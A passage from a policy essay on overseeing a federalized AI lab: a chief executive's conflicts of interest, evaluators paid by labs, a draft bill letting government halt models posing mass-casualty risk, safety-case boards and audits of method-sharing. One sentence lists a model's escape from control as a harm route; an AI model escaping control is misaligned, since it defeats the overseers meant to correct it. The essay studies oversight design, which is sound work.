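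Some researchers might leave with their chief executive. Suppose 40 of the 200 people who understand the training process resign, and the others need six months to learn what those 40 knew. The government would lose twice as much time as the safety tests required, and perhaps some of the people best able to do the tests. *America's Superintelligence Project* gives some reason to expect fewer departures. It predicts that some researchers would refuse to move to a remote, closely watched site, but that many of the best would go because they consider the work a calling. They might be less willing to work for a stranger they thought incompetent. Cash bonuses for staying would keep some of them, without tying their income to the company's share price.

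### Watching an executive who keeps his shares

The last arrangement leaves the chief executive, his stake and his staff in place, and relies on other people to catch him if he favours the company. It keeps their knowledge in the lab and gives nobody a reason to refuse the post. It is also the closest to what the companies have proposed. In a November 30 essay, according to Ya Libnan, Dario Amodei suggested mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators (outside experts working inside the lab).

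The people who oversee labs can have conflicts of interest too. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* describes a draft law that Anthropic offered to Congress in 2026. Evaluators under the Commerce Department would decide whether a model was dangerous enough to stop, but the labs might pay their salaries. Evaluators paid this way would have a reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult. Congress could remove this conflict cheaply by paying the evaluators from the Treasury, or from a fee that every lab had to pay regardless of the evaluators' findings.

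The draft law would not help much with the three-month delay. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. Researchers who want more time usually have puzzling results but no proof of such a danger. Anthropic defended the bill as sensible policy, and a high threshold may be reasonable for a private company that is free to run its own business. In a federalized lab, the government would want to know why its manager had overruled the researchers, even if no one could yet prove such a danger.

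Hastings-Woodhouse would put the burden of proof on the lab. Its technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to a board of independent experts. They would do this before training a model, after the first stage of training, before using the model inside the project and whenever they gave it more access. They could proceed only if a supermajority of the board approved. She models the board on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. That board can only make recommendations on nuclear safety, but Congress would give the new one binding authority. Any member of the technical staff could also stop a training run immediately, though a longer stop would need approval from more senior people.

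Under this system, the chief executive in the example could not start using the model without the board's consent, however much he wanted his $100 million. The system would do less to prevent him from holding a model back too long. Because the board judges technical safety, it would not ordinarily decide whether he must give his method to a competitor.

The board would depend on what it was told. In interviews for *America's Superintelligence Project*, researchers and officials complained that some labs pass information to the government through policy staff who filter it, and do not let technical staff speak to officials directly. These complaints are anonymous, so readers cannot check them, but they came from dozens of people across both groups. The report recommends regular, direct conversations between overseers and researchers, protection for whistleblowers, and a duty to report problems.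 Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a special inspector general with technical staff, and a procedure that lets dissenters stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case.

Auditors could check whether the first lab had fully shared its method by asking the second lab to use it. If the second lab's engineers could not reproduce the result in a small training run within a month, something was probably missing, and the auditors could ask the first lab's researchers what it was. This would be a better test than counting the files, because the receiving lab has a strong incentive to complain. That incentive is also a reason to keep the two labs separate. Forethought points out that a single merged project would leave fewer outsiders with both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing.

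A congressional committee would be too slow to rule on a three-month delay, and few of its members could follow the evidence. It could do more about a failure to share methods between labs. If the second lab was still waiting for the method after six months, the committee could call both chief executives and ask why. But like the Truman Committee, it could not give them orders, and it would have to work in secret, without the publicity that made Truman's criticism effective.

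To watch the chief executive closely, the government would need evaluators who understood the models as well as the lab's own staff did, and it might want to hire them from the lab's competitors. Each evaluator would learn secrets and so add to the risk of a leak. The evaluators could stop the chief executive from doing something, but could not make him do his job well. If he sent the second lab his least helpful engineers and apologized for every delay, they could only report him. Somebody would need the power to dismiss him, and a replacement would have to be ready to take over the next morning.
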